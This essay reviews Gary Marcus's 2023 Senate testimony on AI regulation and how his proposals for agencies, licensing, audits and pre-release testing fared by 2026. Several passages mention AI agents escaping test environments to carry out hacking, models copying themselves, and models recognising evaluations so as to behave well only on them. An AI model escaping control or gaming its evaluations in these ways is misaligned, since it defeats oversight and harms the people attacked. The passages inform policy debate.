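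Richard Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, asked which existing agency could handle AI. Marcus said that several could help, including the Federal Trade Commission, but that a Cabinet-level organisation was needed because of the number of risks and the expertise required. He also wanted an international agency, an idea he had set out in *The Economist* in April. In his opening statement he had suggested something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but devoted to AI safety. He argued that companies would benefit too, because it would be very expensive to train a separate model for each of 190 countries. When Durbin asked how such a body would get its authority, Marcus said this was "probably over my pay grade". Altman gave a more specific answer, pointing to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and to the United States' power over the supply of advanced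 chips.

Marcus explained how the review would work in his answer to Hirono. A developer would have to make a safety case, a documented argument that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. Qualified outsiders would judge whether the developer had dealt with enough of the risks. His example was Auto-GPT, a free program that let a language model use the internet and write code with little supervision. He said it frightened him, and he wanted its makers to show, before releasing it, that they had dealt with the security risks.

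Hirono had also asked how a model decides which requests are harmful, which Marcus said was the central scientific difficulty. He said developers collect examples of harmful content and the system checks whether a new request resembles them, but nobody knows how to build a system that understands harm in general. Marcus has long made a similar criticism of neural networks, that they handle unfamiliar cases poorly.

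When Hawley asked about the pause letter, Marcus said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally" and that the moratorium should instead be on deployment without a good safety case. He suggested that a company might release a product to one million or ten million people and find the problems before it reached 100 million. Altman also preferred audits and tests to a fixed pause, though he said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. Booker said nobody was going to pause, and Marcus agreed.

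Hawley then proposed an alternative to a regulator. He said agencies usually end up serving the industries they oversee, so Congress should let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he said they could take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of a suit works sooner, and Marcus had no real answer. He was more convincing on the gaps in the law. A person slandered by a chatbot may have a case, but it is unclear who could sue over a billion pieces of political misinformation.

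Marcus shared some of Hawley's distrust of agencies. When Senator Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with one, Marcus named regulatory capture, in which rules look strict but achieve little and cost so much to follow that only the largest companies can afford them. Blumenthal, who had been attorney general of Connecticut for twenty years, said Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise the companies would "run circles around them". He said he could think of five failures for every success in regulation, and he included the FDA, which Marcus had used as his model. Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine the systems, which would help with expertise, but he did not say how a government would compete with AI companies for the scientists' time.

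### The written replies

Senators sent Marcus further questions after the hearing. He answered them on 13 June in *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023), and in several places he went beyond his spoken testimony.

His largest addition was on copyright. He proposed that companies train on copyrighted work only if its owner opts in, and that they buy a licence. He also wanted government inspectors to be able to check, at the company's expense, whether any given work is in a system's training data. After perhaps three years, a system that could not identify the sources of its output and compensate their creators would lose legal access to copyrighted material. Marcus conceded that no system could yet do this. The deadline was meant to push companies into inventing one that could, but if they had failed, it would have cut most generative AI off from copyrighted work.

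He also wanted generative systems to watermark their output with hidden signals that show where it came from, so that victims could trace harm to a company. Under his proposal, the company would also be liable for some indirect harms, such as when others used its tools to mass-produce misinformation. Watermarks work best when the developer controls the system, and someone running an open model on their own computer can usually leave them out.

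He saw no way to guarantee teenagers' safety with current chatbots except an age limit, which he thought worth considering. He also expanded on his comparison with clinical trials. A small release for research would need little more than registration, but outside experts would review the safety case for a large release and could demand more data or safeguards. The same rules might apply to driverless cars and large fleets of robots.

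### Elections

Marcus told the Senate that outsiders would use AI to influence American elections and that "democracy itself is threatened". In April 2023 he had feared that digital manipulation would make the 2024 election a "train wreck", according to Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023).

The harm in 2024 was smaller than he feared. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined the uses of AI that *Wired* had collected from that year's elections around the world. Schneier notes in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that half were not deceptive. For each of the 39 that were, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. Their answer, quoted in *Reason*, was a few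 hundred dollars at most. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, a review of the evidence, also concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on election results.

These findings only partly answer Marcus's argument, which was about quantity. At $200 each, a million fakes would cost $200 million without AI and far less with it. But extra supply matters only if people want to see and share the material, and Kapoor and Narayanan think research should focus on that demand. *Wired* could also collect only the cases that somebody had noticed, so its list provides little evidence about private conversations in which a chatbot shifts a person's opinions. Marcus had raised that danger with Hawley, citing an early experiment in which opinionated language models changed their users' views.

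Campaigns used AI much more in the 2026 midterm elections. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). One showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America". But interviews in *Generative Propaganda* (2025) suggest that political creators often make their use of AI obvious to reduce the risk of being sued or harming their reputation.

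Foreign governments have used the technology as well. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 stories for news outlets around the world, and some outlets published them. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, also tested popular chatbots and found that they consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. Marcus had told Booker in 2023 that good tools for detecting misinformation did not exist.

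He was right that people would use AI this way, but it happened later than he predicted. Its effect on voters is still unclear. Bode and Groome write in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026) that basic questions about how well the technology works remain open after the midterms.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Marcus described to the Senate the suicide of a Belgian man who had talked for about six weeks to a chatbot called Eliza, which ran on an open model, GPT-J. His widow was convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot. In an essay written soon after the news, Marcus said that the man was already vulnerable and that nobody could establish how much the chatbot had contributed. But Marcus expected more such incidents, perhaps "hundreds or thousands".

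More cases followed. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI over his death. That October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't measure how many of these people ChatGPT harms, and ChatGPT may help some of them. There is still no reliable count of deaths to compare with Marcus's forecast.

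Even so, this warning has held up better than the one about elections, though Marcus had expected misinformation, cybercrime and job losses to do more damage to society than bad psychiatric advice from chatbots.

### Agents on the internet

Marcus thought a model that only searched the web was probably safe. He worried about models that could also act on the web, for example by ordering equipment or chemicals. Auto-GPT achieved little, because the models of 2023 tended to lose track of long tasks.

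Three years later, AI agents were far more capable. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes the journalist Toluse Olorunnipa, who writes that swarms of AI agents escaped their testing environments in the summer of 2026 and carried out sophisticated hacking attacks. This is close to what Marcus feared from Auto-GPT, but it happened because the agents were good at hacking rather than because they were mediocre.

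It also exposes a gap in his plan. He wanted strict review for widely released products and light rules for research, so the strict review would not cover an agent that escapes from a test before release. Altman's suggestion to Kennedy, to test whether a model can copy itself and escape, fits this case better.

### Altman's sincerity

Early in the hearing, during a discussion of jobs, Marcus supposed that AGI might be 50 years away. He then pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Kennedy later asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance, had no equity in OpenAI, and was doing the job because he loved it.

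Towards the end of the hearing, Marcus told the senators that he was sitting next to Altman and that Altman's sincerity about the risks was apparent in a way that television could not convey.

Marcus had changed his mind about Altman by September 2024, when *Fortune* published an extract from his book *Taming Silicon Valley* under the headline *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (Marcus, 2024). On the second anniversary of the hearing, he wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (Marcus, 2025) that he had believed Altman at the time, "but I probably shouldn't have". Altman had not told the senators that he held an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, or that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which he later gave up. Marcus also wrote that Altman opposed regulation at every opportunity when he returned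 to the Senate in May 2025.

Altman could have changed his mind about regulation in two years without having lied. Marcus has better evidence from 2023, when OpenAI was lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI Act while Altman was asking Congress for rules. But Altman had told Hirono openly that the licences he had in mind were for future systems, so he had promised less than Marcus thought.

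## What became of the rules and agencies he called for?

As of December 2026, the United States still has no federal agency for AI and does not license AI models. There is no international AI agency either. AI companies can let the federal government test their strongest models before release, but no federal law requires them to. Some states have gone further than the federal government, though their rules mostly require companies to disclose information.

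### The agency in *The Economist*

In April 2023, a month before the hearing, *The Economist* published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* by Marcus and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford. They called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" International Agency for AI, with support from governments, large technology companies, non-profit groups, academics and the public. The agency would look for both rules and technical tools, since they expected most problems to need both. They wanted it soon because early choices are hard to undo. They wrote that there might have been less trolling if the internet's designers had thought harder about privacy and anonymity.

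In their essay, Marcus and Reuel left the agency's powers to be decided later, along with its budget, voting and treatment of countries that refused to join. One precedent was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspectors, and an agency like it might send people into data centres. A milder precedent, as The Decoder notes, was the International Civil Aviation Organization, which advises states while they make their own laws. An agency of that kind could only recommend that others carry out inspections.

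Libertarians worried about the undefined powers of the agency Marcus and Reuel had proposed. Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* warns of a government that monitors how people use AI and punishes unapproved uses. Marcus and Reuel had proposed nothing like that, but with the agency's powers undefined, it is fair to ask whether it could do so.

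Marcus recalled in Communications of the ACM that, just before the Senate hearing began, Altman told him he liked the idea. Taken off guard, Marcus answered, "Terrific, you should tell the Senate", and was amazed when Altman did.

### CERN, the IAEA and the FDA

Marcus has used three well-known institutions as models, and each would do a different job.

CERN is a research organisation whose member states share the cost of particle accelerators that none of them would build alone. Marcus first proposed a CERN for AI in the *New York Times* in 2017, arguing that university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems and that companies had little reason to work on them. Such a body could study how to make AI systems reliable and publish what it found, but it would have no authority over companies and would struggle to keep up with them. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs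 a year, while technology companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. Rival countries would also find AI harder to share than particle physics, which has few immediate military or commercial uses.

States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty let IAEA inspectors account for their nuclear material, and the agency can report a breach to the UN Security Council. Inspection is possible because making bomb material takes large plants and leaves traces, whereas a trained AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Inspectors could more easily count the advanced chips used to train models, but that would not show what a model can do. The IAEA also cannot stop a determined government. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

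When Marcus spoke to the Senate, the model he put first was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves products before sale. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective for a stated use, but a chatbot has no single stated use. Someone may ask it for a recipe and then for advice about chest pain, and its developer may alter it every few weeks. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, asked a panel of experts about the comparison. According to the institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024), they called an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and pointed out that nobody agrees on what counts as efficacy for AI. They thought FDA-style checks would suit some stages of the supply chain better than others.

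The same experts also admired the FDA for making companies produce information. A firm that wants approval has to run trials it might otherwise skip. That benefit would apply to AI even if regulators never found a good definition of an effective chatbot.

### "Taming Silicon Valley"

Marcus's *Taming Silicon Valley*, published by the MIT Press in September 2024, makes eight suggestions for AI policy, including data rights, tax reform and several layers of oversight. Much of this extends his Senate testimony. The newer part is an economic argument about who pays when AI does harm.

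Marcus described AI-generated misinformation and voice-clone kidnapping schemes as negative externalities, the economic term for costs that fall on outsiders, such as those from factory smoke. Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, quotes his complaint that the companies want the public to absorb such costs "without them paying a nickel". At the hearing, Marcus doubted that lawsuits would work fast enough. His book gives more weight to making companies pay, and it closes with ways citizens can press for change.

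Reviewers who respected Marcus as a scientist disliked his political proposals. Jewell, in *Book Commentary*, argued that his rules would in practice leave ordinary people with even less power. Rosen, in *AI in the Crosshairs*, thought industry associations could write enforceable guidelines better than national or international bodies could. Two years later, Marcus welcomed a plan close to Rosen's suggestion, though he had seemed unlikely to accept anything like it.

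### A federal agency and a licence

Marcus was one of many people asking for such measures. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for safety review before deployment, audits, licensing and international governance. Marcus was pleased that they backed much of what he and Altman had told the Senate. There is no good evidence that he caused any of the steps described below.

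In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley, the two senators who led the hearing, published a framework for legislation. It proposed an independent oversight body that would have licensed and audited developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Developers would also have had to disclose essential information about their training data. Two years later the senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced model without taking part.

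Neither the rules nor the agencies Marcus called for have become law. As of October 2026, Congress had proven inactive on AI, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026), though it has many draft bills. According to the headline of a commentary Marcus co-wrote for Fortune in May 2026, there were 1,200 American AI bills and no good way to judge them.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, auditors would examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).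 Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power to block models would be close to what Marcus wanted in 2023. But the draft would also override state laws, leaving little other regulation to fall back on if the federal rules turned out weak.

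### Testing before release

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. In *AI’s ‘Fog of War’* (2023), Marcus said that officials had done their best within their limits, but "the order doesn’t really have teeth". A president cannot make law, and the order did not require a review before large-scale deployment, which Marcus calls a preflight check. The order was also easy to undo, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In December 2025 he signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

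The administration then partly reversed course. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how well a model could attack computer systems. Trump postponed one order on testing because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead, then signed another less than two weeks later, on 2 June, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

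The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs federal agencies to design a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. One clause bars reading these provisions as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance.

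In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Marcus accepts that this is preflight testing "to some degree", but objects that the system is not transparent, independent, broad or mandatory. All four objections are fair, because the results are classified, the government runs the tests itself, the tests cover only cyber risks, and a developer can decline to take part. The tests would not check whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice.

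His post was mainly about a better proposal, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in July 2026. Hassabis called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The laboratories would pay for the body, but Fortune (2026) notes that Hassabis wanted independent experts and people from the open-source community on its board.

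Marcus called the FINRA model "excellent", provided it came with transparency and independence. His support is surprising because the regulated companies would fund the regulator, and he had warned the Senate about regulatory capture. He may have thought it the best plan with a chance of adoption. A reader commenting under the post objected that developers can train models to recognise public tests and behave well on them, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to detect emissions tests, while secret tests would require outsiders to take the results on trust.

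### Independent audits

Audits have made more progress, mostly in the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The act covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

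Illinois has gone furthest. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law takes effect in 2027, but the audits start in 2028. An annual audit can come months after a release, so it does not replace the pre-release review Marcus asked for.

At the federal level, the only outcome is a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Each company will set up internal controls, hire an external auditor to assess them, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports.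 The accord leaves open whether Congress should later write these steps into law.

### Training data

Marcus's two copyright proposals, an opt-in rule and inspections of training data, have fared worst. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to provide a general summary of the data they used, and the European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty for general-purpose models. A novelist can learn very little from these summaries about whether her own novel was used.

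American courts have not adopted the opt-in principle either. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies.

### A global body

The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but neither can inspect a company. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Governments have yet to answer his call.

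Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

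China says it wants a global organisation open to all countries and not led by the United States, as ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports. Hassabis's body would be American-led, and its power over foreign companies would come from access to the American market. These are at least two rival ideas of a global regulator, and Marcus and Reuel's neutral agency matches neither government's plan very well. The most practical step so far is a small one, a channel for handling AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to open in September 2026.

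### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that requiring approval before release would slow innovation. Altman, who asked for licences in 2023, now makes this objection. On 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would affect America's position in AI, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman did not reject every rule, but his answer was still far from his earlier position.

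Marcus replied in an October 2025 talk by comparing AI with aircraft (Zuckerman, 2025). People fly partly because they believe somebody other than the manufacturer has checked the plane, so safety rules helped to create the market. But a review adds little safety if the company ends up reviewing itself. American regulators let Boeing do much of the certification work on its 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

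Small firms have a separate complaint, that the cost of reviews would fall hardest on them. A $5 million review would hardly affect a company with $500 million in revenue, but it might keep a start-up from ever releasing anything. Marcus shares the concern. In slides for a talk at the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office, he again proposed national agencies and an international one, and called regulatory capture "the nightmare". His lighter rules for small research releases would spare some of these firms the cost.

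A threshold based on the number of users works less well for open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer cannot know in advance whether a thousand or a hundred million people will use such a model, and cannot recall it afterwards. The review would have to come before publication, when the model has no users, and that is the burden small developers fear. Marcus has not explained how his threshold would apply to open models.

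Trump told reporters in September that the race with China would have a winner and a loser and no second place. In his 2025 talk, Marcus made light of the military stakes. He said chatbots cope badly with novel situations, and asked whether China would "drown Taiwan in poorly written boilerplate". That reply is less convincing now that the National Security Agency has the job of judging how well such models can attack computer networks. The incident channel supports a better answer, that rivals can agree on some safety measures while they compete. But Trump said he had not wanted to do even that much, "because we’re leading".

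### His position in autumn 2026

By September 2026 the industry had started to sound more like Marcus. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that humanity would probably lose control of AI. Within days Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that development needed to slow down. On the day of the White House accord Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had to make "very confident safety cases", the same term Marcus had used in the Senate. But Marcus wanted qualified outsiders to judge those cases, and present federal rules let OpenAI judge its own.

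He gave his view of the accord that evening in a PBS News interview headlined *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). A week later, former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar case to the New York City Council. Coxon told the council that the companies still followed the start-up rule of breaking things and fixing them later.

Marcus has also become more willing to call for a halt. In 2023 he signed the pause letter with reservations. In June 2026 Marcus (2026) wrote on X that pausing or slowing down "is a choice", and that tremendous harm would result if the leading laboratories kept refusing. In October, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) listed deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacking attacks, and concluded that one could easily argue that generative AI had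 so far been "a net detriment to society". He conceded that friends of his had got a lot out of it, mainly for coding, and that it had damaged employment less than some people expected. The essay does not weigh the benefits against the harms in numbers, and he presents its conclusion as a judgement.

Marcus objects to generative AI as companies now build and sell it. He has never argued that all AI is beyond control, and the public research he has wanted since 2017 would make little sense if it were.
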